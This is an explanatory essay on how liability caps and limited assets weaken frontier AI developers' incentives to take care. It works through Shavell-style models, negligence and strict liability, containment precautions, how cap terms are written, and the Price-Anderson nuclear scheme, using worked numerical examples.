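# Judgment-proof AI developers and the deterrent effect of a liability cap

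## What a liability cap limits and what it means to be judgment-proof

When a company injures people or damages their property, the victims can often sue under tort law, and a court can order the company to pay them money, called damages. A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a firm must pay for one incident, however large the harm. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Either way, once the harm exceeds the cap or what the firm can pay, a worse accident costs the firm nothing extra, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

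How much a cap weakens a firm's incentives depends on how much the firm could pay without it. Suppose a statute caps damages at $2 billion. The cap doesn't change the incentives of a firm that could never pay more than $50 million, but a firm that could pay $500 billion may lose most of its incentive to prevent very large accidents.

### How damages give a firm a reason to take care

Suppose a developer's AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, say by helping someone shut down a power grid. Better safeguards would cost $1.5 million a year and halve that chance, reducing the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) from $10 million a year to $5 million. The safeguards are worth having because they would save society $5 million a year, which is more than they cost.

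Without liability, the developer would bear the full cost of the safeguards and get little of the benefit. If it expects to pay for whatever harm it causes, it saves the $5 million itself, so it buys the safeguards out of self-interest.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, explained that customers who can see how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, which pushes the seller towards safety even without lawsuits. But people who lose power in a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so they have no such influence on its prices.

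Liability can affect both how cautiously a firm does something, which economists call care, and how much of it the firm does, which they call the level of activity. For an AI developer, care includes testing models for dangerous capabilities and building safeguards against misuse. Activity includes how many powerful models it trains and how widely it releases them.

A firm with too little to lose can take on activities that are too risky and take too little care in carrying them out. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it stands to lose only $100 million. It might also spend too little on making the plant safe.

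### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

In the simplest economic model, strict liability and negligence both lead a firm that can pay in full to take the right amount of care. But in the example above, the safeguards still leave $5 million a year of expected harm. A strictly liable developer must count that sum when deciding whether to release the model at all. Under negligence, a developer that has installed the required safeguards owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it can ignore the $5 million and may release too much.

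Courts also have less to establish under strict liability, where they need to determine only whether the firm caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the firm took, which could be hard with AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, strictly liable. One of its reasons is that the evidence of negligence is inside the developers' own labs, where victims cannot see it.

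US developers are already subject to negligence law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company whose researchers test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes serious damage. The company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. A court could also class frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would bring strict liability, but courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. The paper leaves open what mix of the two rules would be best. Strict liability gives developers a clearer incentive to go beyond what regulators demand, but it is also more likely to discourage useful work, since much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than its developers.

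Liability can also discourage a developer from studying its model's dangers, because the records could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Ramakrishnan has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that this makes liability, on its own, a partly perverse way to govern frontier AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers do so. If the argument is right, some of the incentive that a cap removes had little value to begin with. The argument applies most strongly to negligence, where the case depends on what the firm knew and did, and less to strict liability, where the firm pays regardless.

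### Judgment-proof is a matter of degree

In Shavell's best-known illustration, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that leads to a $100,000 judgment the same as one that leads to a $30,000 judgment, because it loses $30,000 either way. The victims do not recover the other $70,000 of the larger judgment.

Shavell called a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it owes, though some writers reserve the term for a party with no assets at all. Shavell's wider sense is more useful here because AI developers do have assets. In this sense, whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as well as on the firm's assets. An injurer with $30,000 is not judgment-proof against a $20,000 claim, while a very rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cited estimates that Hurricane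 Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argued that no single AI firm could pay for a catastrophe on the largest scale.

Insurance could cover harm that exceeds a firm's assets, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses the injurer would not have had to pay without the policy.

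Friedman distinguished two failures that follow when a firm cannot pay. One is a failure of deterrence, in which the firm takes too little care, and the other is a failure of compensation, in which victims go without money they are owed. Deterrence depends on what the firm's owners lose and compensation on what the victims receive, and these sums can be very different. A government fund could pay every victim in full without costing the owners anything, which would leave the firm no more careful than before. Conversely, a huge judgment could destroy a company whose worth lay mostly in the profits investors expected from it. The owners would lose all of that value, but much of it would vanish before any victim could collect it.

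A cap can therefore do well by one measure and badly by the other. For deterrence, the right measure of a firm's ability to pay is the most that the firm and its owners can lose from a judgment, including value that nobody else gains.

### The smallest of three amounts

Shavell concluded that a legal ceiling on damages leads to too little care and too much activity when the injurer would otherwise pay for all the harm. For a firm that could not have paid for all the harm, the fair comparison is with what it would have paid without the ceiling.

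Three amounts decide that. The first is the firm's payable liability. Harm, *h*, means the full loss to society, whether or not anyone can sue for it, and only part of it becomes a debt. A victim may never learn that an AI system was involved, for instance, and a court may find that nobody could have foreseen the injury. The payable share, *s*, is the fraction of the harm that the firm ends up owing in damages, settlements or fines. Payable liability is *s* × *h*, before any cap or insolvency. The second amount is the cap, *K*, and the third is the firm's ability to pay, *A*. The firm pays whichever is smallest:

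payment = min(*s* × *h*, *K*, *A*)

If the payable share of the $10 billion accident is 60%, payable liability is $6 billion. A legislature is considering a $2 billion cap. Three hypothetical developers could each cause the accident.

| Developer | Ability to pay | Payment without the cap | Payment with the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | None |
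| Mid-sized firm | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Giant | $500 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The start-up is judgment-proof and would run out of money far below the cap, so the cap makes no difference to it. The mid-sized firm is also judgment-proof, but the cap still halves what it would pay. The giant, which could have paid everything it owed, gets the largest reduction. Even without a cap, it would have paid only $6 billion of a $10 billion harm.

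In the same example, suppose liability is strict and each firm can halve the 1 in 1,000 risk by buying the safeguards that cost $1.5 million a year. Without the cap, the safeguards save the giant $3 million a year in expected payments and the mid-sized firm $2 million, so both buy them. With the cap, each saves only $1 million, so neither does. The cap's marginal deterrent effect is this change in a firm's incentive, beyond the limit already set by the firm's ability to pay. The effect is zero for the start-up, which saves $25,000 a year with or without the cap and never buys the safeguards.

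Under negligence, the result can be different. If a court would treat the safeguards as part of reasonable care, a firm that installs them escapes liability altogether. It then saves its whole expected payment, whereas a strictly liable firm saves only half. Even with the cap, the giant and the mid-sized firm would each save $2 million a year, so both still buy the safeguards. The start-up's saving rises to only $50,000, so it still does not buy them. Shavell found more generally that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care under both rules, but less under negligence than under strict liability. Negligence's advantage depends on courts setting the standard correctly and detecting firms that fall short of it.

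Whether a cap is high or low depends on the firm and the size of the harm. Raised to $8 billion, the cap would not change any firm's payment for the $10 billion harm. If the harm were $50 billion and the payable share stayed at 60%, the giant would owe $30 billion without the cap but pay only $8 billion with it. The mid-sized firm would pay its $4 billion either way.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

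Some proposals for governing AI borrow from US nuclear power law, which has combined limited liability with compulsory insurance since the 1950s. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that frontier developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and should have to insure against that liability. Trout argued that the premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

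Trout answered the objection that a cap invites carelessness by arguing that a firm's solvency limits its liability anyway, so a cap set well above what the firm could pay, together with compulsory insurance, is better than no cap. This argument is sound, but it depends on the cap really being above what the firm could pay. Trout also suggested that raising a cap much beyond about $200 billion would probably reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful.

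Whether a figure like that exceeds what a developer can pay now depends heavily on which developer it is. According to Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026), the US start-up Arcee built a model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million, and investors valued the company at more than $1 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion. A court cannot simply collect a company's market value, so these figures are only a first indication of ability to pay. Still, Anthropic's value is on the order of a thousand times Arcee's, so a single dollar figure is unlikely to suit both.

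Assessing a proposed cap takes four steps:

1. Read its terms: which firms and harms it covers, how high it is, and what a firm must do to qualify.
2. Measure what the developer and its owners could lose without the cap, and check whether they could move assets out of reach.
3. Estimate how much the developer would owe for harms of different sizes.
4. Compare its payments with and without the cap at each size of harm, and weight the differences by how likely each size is.

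## How much care a firm takes when a cap or its own assets limit what it pays

Comparing a firm's payments with and without a cap shows how much money the cap saves the firm. Estimating how much less care the firm takes also requires a model of how firms decide what to spend on safety. Most later work builds on the model in Shavell's 1986 article.

### Shavell's model

A firm does something that might injure people who cannot protect themselves. It chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the firm spends more, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. An accident causes a fixed amount of harm, *h*, which may exceed what the firm is able to pay, *A*.

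Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Economists call this the efficient level. At that point, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable firm that can pay in full faces the same two costs as society, so it chooses efficient care of its own accord. A firm that cannot pay in full minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. It keeps buying care until the last dollar saves it one dollar, but it counts only its own losses, so it stops too early. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, gave a short version of the stopping rule:

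−*p*′(*x*) × *A* = 1

Here −*p*′(*x*) is the amount by which one more dollar of care reduces the probability of an accident.

Under strict liability, according to the first part of Shavell's Proposition 1, a firm with very few assets takes no care, because even the first dollar it spends on care, which is the most effective, reduces its expected liability by less than a dollar. Above a certain level of assets, a firm takes more care the more assets it has, until it can pay for the whole harm.

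Suppose an AI developer that takes no care has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, all of which it would owe in damages. Suppose also that

*p*(*x*) = 2% × e^(−*x*/0.2)

where *x* is annual spending on care in billions of dollars. Each additional $139 million of care then halves the chance of an accident. If the developer is strictly liable and can pay in full, it spends $460 million a year and brings the chance down to 0.2%. If it can lose only $50 billion, it spends $320 million, and the chance is 0.4%.

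A developer that can lose only $10 billion spends nothing on care. Its first million dollars of care would cut the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 million to a firm with $100 billion at stake but only $1 million to this developer, so it would break even on the first million and lose money on the next.

### Why negligence works for firms with fewer assets

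The second part of Proposition 1 deals with negligence. The model assumes the court requires the efficient level of care, which in the example is $460 million a year. A developer that spends this much owes nothing if an accident happens, so $460 million is its whole cost.

If the developer with $50 billion chose to be negligent, its cheapest option would be to spend $320 million on care, as it would under strict liability. It would then face a 0.4% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $200 million, for a total expected cost of $520 million. Complying costs less, so the developer takes efficient care, which it would not do under strict liability.

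Because taking the required care removes all remaining liability, a firm will still comply when the most it could lose is considerably less than the harm it might cause.

A negligence rule stops inducing efficient care when a developer has too few assets. A developer with $30 billion would pay $460 million to comply, but only $420 million in care and expected damages if it were negligent. It therefore chooses to be negligent and spends $220 million on care, as it would under strict liability. In this example, developers take the same care under both rules if their assets are below about $36.8 billion, which is the harm divided by the mathematical constant e. Developers with between $36.8 billion and $100 billion take efficient care under a negligence rule and too little under strict liability.

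### Adding a cap

In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) used a single symbol in their model for a liability cap and the firm's assets, because either one limits what the firm pays.

Let *L* be the payable liability. The cap reduces the owners' loss from an accident by

*R*(*L*) = min(*L*, *A*) − min(*L*, *K*, *A*)

A cap reduces what a firm pays only if the cap, *K*, is lower than the most the firm can pay, *A*. The reduction then depends on the liability, *L*. It is zero for liabilities up to *K*, *L* − *K* for liabilities between *K* and *A*, and *A* − *K* for larger liabilities, because the firm could not pay more than *A* even without the cap. The table shows the reductions for a developer that can lose $50 billion and has a $16 billion cap.

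| Payable liability | Owners' loss without the cap | Owners' loss with the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $16 billion | $14 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $16 billion | $34 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $16 billion | $34 billion |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $16 billion | $34 billion |

The effect on incentives depends on what a safeguard does. Suppose that without the safeguard the probability of an accident is *p*₀ and the payable liability is *L*₀, and that with it they are *p*₁ and *L*₁. Under strict liability, the cap's marginal deterrent effect on the decision to buy the safeguard is

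*p*₀ × *R*(*L*₀) − *p*₁ × *R*(*L*₁)

This is the amount by which the cap shrinks the firm's expected saving from the safeguard.

If the safeguard only makes accidents rarer, the liability from an accident is the same with or without it, and the formula becomes (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *R*(*L*). A cap below *A* therefore weakens the incentive to prevent every accident with a liability above *K*, including those large enough to bankrupt the firm without the cap. In a $500 billion accident, the developer in the table would lose $16 billion with the cap, instead of $50 billion without it.

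If the safeguard only makes accidents smaller, the formula becomes *p* × (*R*(*L*₀) − *R*(*L*₁)). Reducing a $500 billion liability to $300 billion would save this developer nothing even without the cap, because both amounts exceed its assets, so the cap doesn't weaken its incentive to make that reduction. The cap does remove the incentive to reduce liabilities between *K* and *A*, where each dollar of reduction would otherwise have saved the firm a dollar.

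Under negligence, a firm that buys a safeguard the law requires owes nothing afterwards, so the second term disappears and the firm's saving from the safeguard falls by *p*₀ × *R*(*L*₀). The firm changes its behavior only if this loss makes negligence cheaper than buying the safeguard. A firm that does not know how large an accident would be has to average the reductions over all possible sizes.

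### How much care the cap removes

Under strict liability, caps of different heights have these effects on the developer in the example:

| What the developer can lose | Care per year | Chance of an accident per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $100 billion | $0.46 billion | 0.2% | $0.2 billion |
| $50 billion, with no cap | $0.32 billion | 0.4% | $0.4 billion |
| $50 billion, with a $60 billion cap | $0.32 billion | 0.4% | $0.4 billion |
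| $50 billion, with a $16 billion cap | $0.09 billion | 1.25% | $1.25 billion |
| $50 billion, with a $10 billion cap | None | 2% | $2 billion |

The $60 billion cap makes no difference, since the developer would run out of money before reaching it. Under the $16 billion cap, the developer spends about $230 million a year less on care, but the expected harm rises by $850 million a year. With a $10 billion cap, it stops taking care altogether.

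A developer with $200 billion in assets responds differently to the same caps. It can pay for the whole accident, so without a cap it spends $460 million on care. The $60 billion cap reduces that to about $360 million and raises the chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.33%. The $16 billion cap reduces its spending on care to $90 million, the same as the smaller developer's.

Under a negligence rule, a lower cap is enough to maintain full care, for the same reason that lower assets are enough. With a $40 billion cap, both developers still spend the full $460 million on care, because being negligent becomes cheaper only when the cap falls below $36.8 billion. With the $16 billion cap, both cut their spending on care to $90 million, because complying would still cost $460 million, while a negligent developer would expect to pay about $290 million in care and damages together. In the previous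 section's numerical example, by contrast, a single cheap safeguard was worth buying under negligence even with the cap.

A cap also affects whether a firm goes ahead with an activity at all. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm (one that cares only about its average gains and losses) goes ahead if its benefit exceeds the cost of care plus expected damages, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*. It ought to do so only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. Suppose a developer would earn $400 million a year from releasing a model, before paying for care or accidents. With $50 billion at stake and no cap, care and expected damages under strict liability would come to $520 million a year, so the developer would hold the model back. With a $16 billion cap, they would come to about $290 million, so it would release the model. Care and expected harm would then cost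 society about $1.34 billion a year. The release might still be worthwhile if other people gained enough from the model, but the developer's decision doesn't depend on whether they do.

The size of these effects depends on the formula for *p*(*x*), which was chosen for illustration. Under this formula, halving what a developer can lose doubles the chance of an accident, as long as the developer takes any care. Real safeguards may reduce risk in discrete steps rather than gradually. A test that costs $1 million and cuts the chance of an accident by a full percentage point is worth buying for any firm with more than $100 million at stake, so a $16 billion cap would not discourage firms from buying it. A low cap most discourages spending on safeguards that are expensive or that only slightly reduce the probability of a very large accident.

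### Precautions that make accidents smaller

In Shavell's model, care affects how often accidents happen but not how severe they are. Much safety work, however, aims to reduce severity. For example, a developer might limit how quickly a model can act on outside systems, or make sure it can shut the model down soon after something goes wrong.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, showed that the effect of a ceiling on payments depends on whether care makes accidents rarer or smaller. In their model, care that makes accidents rarer falls gradually as the ceiling comes down, but when care only makes accidents smaller, a firm takes either efficient care or none. A firm that intends to keep the harm below the ceiling takes efficient care because it pays for all of the harm. If it intends to let the harm exceed the ceiling, it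 spends nothing on reducing it, since it pays the same amount however bad the accident is.

Without a cap, a strictly liable developer with $200 billion in assets would save $130 billion per accident by using a containment system that cut its liability from $150 billion to $20 billion. With a $16 billion cap, it would save nothing, because it would pay $16 billion either way.

A cap above $20 billion can still be too low to make the developer buy containment. Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 0.2% a year and containment costs $100 million a year. Society gains $260 million a year from containment, so the developer should buy it. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's condition is that the cap must be at least the harm that remains with the precaution, plus the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of an accident. Here, that is $20 billion plus $50 billion, or $70 billion. With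 a $60 billion cap, containment would save the developer $40 billion in an accident, or $80 million a year on average, which is less than the $100 million it costs.

Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing once it had installed a containment system that the law required, so the ceiling would need to be only $50 billion. That is still two and a half times the liability that remains after containment.

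A firm may also replace one kind of precaution with the other. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that either a legal cap or a lack of assets could lead a firm to give up on limiting the damage from accidents and then spend more than the efficient amount on preventing them.

Suppose the $200 billion developer can buy containment for $100 million a year, and prevention on the terms of the earlier example. The efficient plan is to buy containment and spend about $140 million on prevention, which leaves a 1% chance of a $20 billion accident. With a $30 billion cap and strict liability, the developer drops containment and spends $220 million on prevention. Accidents become a third less likely, but each one causes $150 billion of harm, so the expected harm rises from $200 million a year to $1 billion.

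A cap of this kind leaves the developer with a good reason to avoid accidents but no reason to stop an accident from getting worse once the liability has passed the cap. This is especially worrying if the main concern is catastrophe, because anyone judging such a developer by its accident record, or by its budget for preventing misuse, would think the cap had made it more careful.

A developer that owes only a share of the harm it causes has too little incentive to contain an accident, but the incentive doesn't vanish above a certain size, as it does with a ceiling on what the developer pays. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan compared ceilings with what they called the disappearing defendant problem, in which injurers escape some of their liability because victims cannot find them or cannot prove the cause. If the developer owes 60% of the harm and has no cap, containment still saves it 60 cents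 for each dollar of harm avoided.

Their analysis also shows that a cap's effect on deterrence depends on whether a firm always escapes part of its liability or sometimes escapes all of it. Suppose the harm is $100 billion and the cap is $70 billion. If the firm always owes 60% of the harm, it owes $60 billion and never reaches the cap. If it instead has a 60% chance of owing everything, its expected payment is $60 billion without the cap and $42 billion with it. The cap weakens deterrence only in the second case, even though the firm owes an average of 60% of the harm before the cap in both.

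### Paying for care out of the assets at risk

In Shavell's model, taking care does not reduce the money that victims could collect. This assumption fits a driver paying attention to the road better than a company buying safety equipment. Miceli and Segerson present a simplified version of a 1990 model by the economist T. R. Beard, in which the injurer pays for care out of the same assets that would pay damages.

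Under strict liability, care is cheaper for a firm that could not pay in full for an accident, because money spent on care reduces what the victims can collect. If an accident happens, the firm loses everything it has left, however much it spent on care. It therefore bears the cost of care only if there is no accident, so each dollar of care effectively costs it one dollar times the probability of no accident. Miceli and Segerson found that this discount can lead a firm with assets close to or a little above the harm to take more than efficient care. Once the firm has enough to pay for both its care and the harm, care drops back to the efficient level.

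However, the discount is only as large as the probability of a catastrophe, which is low. In the example, it is worth 0.4 cents on the dollar to the developer with $50 billion. When care is paid out of its assets, that developer spends about half a million dollars a year less, out of $320 million, because spending on care also leaves it with slightly less to protect. A developer with just over $100 billion overspends by less than half a million dollars too.

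In *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, Friehe and Tabbach found that when injurers use both kinds of care, their spending on care can exceed the efficient level under negligence as well as strict liability, and that giving them more assets can raise the total cost to society. For an AI developer, hiring outside testers costs money straight away, while delaying a release to investigate a problem might count partly as non-monetary care. A high safety budget alone would not show that a developer was taking enough care of both kinds.

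Whatever its size, Beard's effect does not support a low cap. As Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan pointed out, a legal cap stays the same however much the firm spends on safety. If a firm owes at most $16 billion and has $50 billion, spending a dollar on care does not reduce what it would owe, so Beard's effect does not arise. The firm takes too little care, as Shavell's simpler model predicts.

### How far negligence can make up for a cap

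Negligence looked better than strict liability in the example because a negligent developer had to pay for every accident. In practice, the developer might escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful.

If the developer with $50 billion spends $320 million on care instead of the required $460 million, its chance of an accident is 0.4% instead of 0.2%, so half of its accidents would have happened even with the required care. If courts could identify these accidents and excused the developer from paying for them, its expected damages would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Negligence would then cost it $420 million in total, less than the $460 million cost of complying, so it would choose to be negligent.

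Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed that this holds more generally for care that only makes accidents rarer. If a firm pays only for accidents that its negligence caused, and its payment is limited to less than the harm, it takes no more care than under strict liability. The $40 billion cap, which did not reduce care under the simple negligence rule, would then reduce spending on care to about $280 million. For precautions that make accidents less severe, negligence still leads firms to take more care than strict liability does.

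In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) found that when care costs money, injurers who cannot pay damages in full, whether companies or individuals, take more care under strict liability than under negligence. When care is non-monetary, MacMinn found the opposite for risk-averse injurers. Part of the explanation is that an injurer that has to pay after fewer accidents gets a smaller discount on care. This effect is small when the probability of an accident is well below 1%. It matters much more whether courts can distinguish accidents caused by negligence from other accidents. For AI, that may depend on which side has to prove what would have happened if the developer had been careful.

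Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, showed that when limited liability makes negligence cheaper for a firm than meeting the full standard of care, a lower standard can make the firm more careful. With a $16 billion cap, the developer in the example ignores a $460 million requirement and spends $90 million on care. If the law required $290 million, complying would be slightly cheaper than negligence, so the developer would spend that much, and the chance of an accident would fall from 1.25% to a little under 0.5%.

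Ganuza and Gomez were writing about firms with limited assets, but the arithmetic is the same for a cap. To use their rule, a court would have to know what each firm could lose and how much different amounts of care would achieve. A lower standard would also be a mistake for firms that would have met the full one. The lower standard only partly makes up for the cap, since the developer still spends $170 million less on care than it should.

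### Risk aversion and other motives

The results so far apply to a firm that cares only about its average gains and losses. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) covers risk-averse injurers, who would pay extra to avoid a large loss. Such an injurer takes more care as its assets rise towards the size of the harm. Once it can pay in full, further wealth may make it less careful, because a loss of the same size hurts a richer party less. In Friehe's numerical example, an accident costs 10 units, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with 15.6 or more.

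A firm that can't pay in full is therefore not always less careful than one that can, but this doesn't mean that a cap would make a firm more careful. Friehe compared injurers with different amounts of wealth, whereas a cap leaves the firm's wealth unchanged and reduces what it loses in an accident, which usually gives it less reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) treats firms as typically risk-neutral. That is reasonable for a large listed company whose shareholders also own shares in many other companies, but less so for one controlled by a founder whose fortune depends on it.

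Liability also uses up money that a firm could have invested in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the companies that build products on its system. Making the provider liable increases safety investment directly, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to invest. Either effect can be larger. In one version of the model, the provider recovers the cost through higher access fees, and safety investment doesn't change. If that happened in practice, a cap on the provider's liability would remove little deterrence. This argument is less convincing for rare catastrophes than for routine costs, because a firm cannot set a fee to cover a liability it has not thought about.

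Trout lists several reasons why firms may not respond to liability as the simple models assume, including optimism about risks and the expectation of a government bailout. An overconfident developer may take too little care with or without a cap, and a cap weakens its incentive to take care by less than the formula implies, because it already underestimates the danger. Expecting a bailout works more like a lower *A*. If the owners of the $50 billion developer expected the government to step in once they had lost $10 billion, a $16 billion cap would not change their incentives, and they would have too little reason to take care even without the cap. *A* in the formula should therefore be the most the owners expect to lose.

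## Reading a proposed cap's terms

The dollar figure in a proposal is often not the *K* that belongs in the calculation. Under US nuclear law, a limit of about $16 billion can cost the company that caused an accident less than $200 million. An Illinois bill with a $1 billion threshold would have let some AI developers pay nothing. To find the right *K*, a reader has to ask:

1. Once the harm passes the limit, does the firm still pay up to the limit, or nothing at all?
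2. Does the limit apply to each incident or to a whole year?
3. Which payments count towards it?
4. What conduct makes the firm lose its protection?
5. Is liability strict?
6. Whom else can the victims sue?
7. Who pays for harm above the limit?

### A ceiling or a threshold shield

A cap limits what a firm pays to *K*, however bad the accident is. A threshold shield removes the firm's liability entirely once the harm exceeds a stated size. The table compares a $2 billion cap with a shield that starts at $2 billion. It covers the giant and the start-up from the first section, which can pay $500 billion and $50 million respectively, and assumes that each would otherwise be liable for all of the harm.

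| Harm | Giant, with the cap | Giant, with the shield | Start-up, with the cap | Start-up, with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $2.1 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing |

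The calculation treats a shield as no cap below the threshold and a *K* of zero above it. A shield therefore affects even firms too poor for a cap to matter. The start-up would go bankrupt long before its liability reached a $2 billion cap, but with the shield it keeps the $50 million it would otherwise lose.

A shield can also make a larger accident cheaper for the firm than a smaller one. If the giant could limit a $2.1 billion accident to $1.9 billion, doing so would cost it $1.9 billion. Under a cap, the firm may have no incentive to contain an accident, but containing it never increases what the firm owes.

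### What counts towards the limit

Suppose criminals use the same flaw in a model to attack five banks in one year, and the developer would owe $3 billion for each attack without a cap. With a cap of $2 billion per incident, the developer pays $10 billion if a court counts five incidents, but only $2 billion if the court treats the flaw as a single incident. With a cap of $2 billion per year, it pays $2 billion either way, and after the first attack its liability gives it no reason to prevent the other four. The definition of an incident matters a great deal for AI because many customers can use copies of one model at once, and every copy has the same flaws.

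A cap may limit only the compensation that victims receive. The firm then pays fines, its own legal costs and any punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) on top. If *D* is the compensation it owes and *F* is everything the cap leaves out, the owners lose

min(min(*D*, *K*) + *F*, *A*)

In the first section's example, an accident left each developer owing $6 billion, and the cap was $2 billion. Suppose each developer also owes $1 billion in fines and legal costs that the cap doesn't cover. The cap still saves the giant $4 billion, because the giant pays the extra $1 billion either way. The mid-sized firm, which can pay only $4 billion in total, now loses $3 billion with the cap instead of $2 billion, so the cap saves it $1 billion, half as much as before.

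If legal costs count towards the limit, the most the firm can lose stays the same, but less of the money reaches the victims.

### Fault, other defendants and harm above the limit

Some proposals withdraw the protection if the firm behaved badly enough. If *q* is the probability that a court withdraws a cap, and *L* is the payable liability, the firm expects to pay

*q* × min(*L*, *A*) + (1 − *q*) × min(*L*, *K*, *A*)

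With a 10% chance of losing the $2 billion cap, the giant expects to pay $2.4 billion for a $6 billion liability, so its effective *K* is $2.4 billion. But the giant can influence *q*. If recklessness forfeits the cap, being reckless adds $4 billion to what the giant would owe. Once it is careful enough not to be reckless, only the capped $2 billion gives it a reason to take more care.

Whether liability is strict affects how low *K* can go before the firm takes less care, though it doesn't change *K* itself. In the previous section's example, any cap below $100 billion reduced care under strict liability, but only a cap below $36.8 billion did so under a simple negligence rule.

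Exclusive liability, a rule that victims can sue only the developer, raises the developer's payable share, so the developer reaches the cap sooner. It also removes a reason for the businesses that use the model to be careful. If victims can sue those businesses too, the developer could pay more than *K*. For example, a bank that had compensated its customers might try to recover the money from the developer, and the cap might not cover that kind of claim.

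The developer pays the same amount whether taxpayers cover the harm above the limit or the victims bear it. Who pays *below* the limit can matter much more, because when other companies share the bill, the *K* for the firm that caused the accident is only its own share.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power by limiting what plant operators could owe the public after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

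| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payments | Every operator, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | Every operator, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No set amount |

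With 95 reactors in the scheme, the first three layers total about $16.3 billion. The third, a surcharge, applies only if a court finds that the claims may exceed the first two.

Suppose an accident leads to $5 billion of claims. The insurers pay $500 million, and the operators pay the other $4.5 billion, split equally among the 95 reactors at about $47 million each. A company with one reactor pays that amount whether or not its reactor caused the accident. However large the accident, it pays no more than about $166 million, so that is the *K* to use for an operator with one reactor. For an operator with 20 reactors, *K* is about $3.3 billion.

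The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the shared layer as the industry insuring itself. Like other insurance, it compensates victims better than it deters the company that has the accident. The first layer has the same weakness, because an accident with $300 million of claims costs the operator nothing directly, though its premiums may rise. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was only about $1.1 million a year.

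Operators that pay for one another's accidents have a reason to watch one another. Trout described how nuclear companies inspect plants and share good practice through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In one case, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer. The few companies that build frontier models might watch one another even more closely, because each would bear a larger share of the payments. If five developers split them equally, each would pay a fifth, compared with about 1% for a single reactor.

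The scheme's smaller terms also affect *K*. The American Nuclear Society puts the total at approximately $16.1 billion per incident. It adds that operators pay their share in annual installments, which is cheaper for them than a single payment, and that the amounts rise with inflation every five years. Without such an adjustment, a cap falls in real terms every year. The $500 million insurance policy has a lifetime limit for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells it, so claims from one accident leave less cover for the next.

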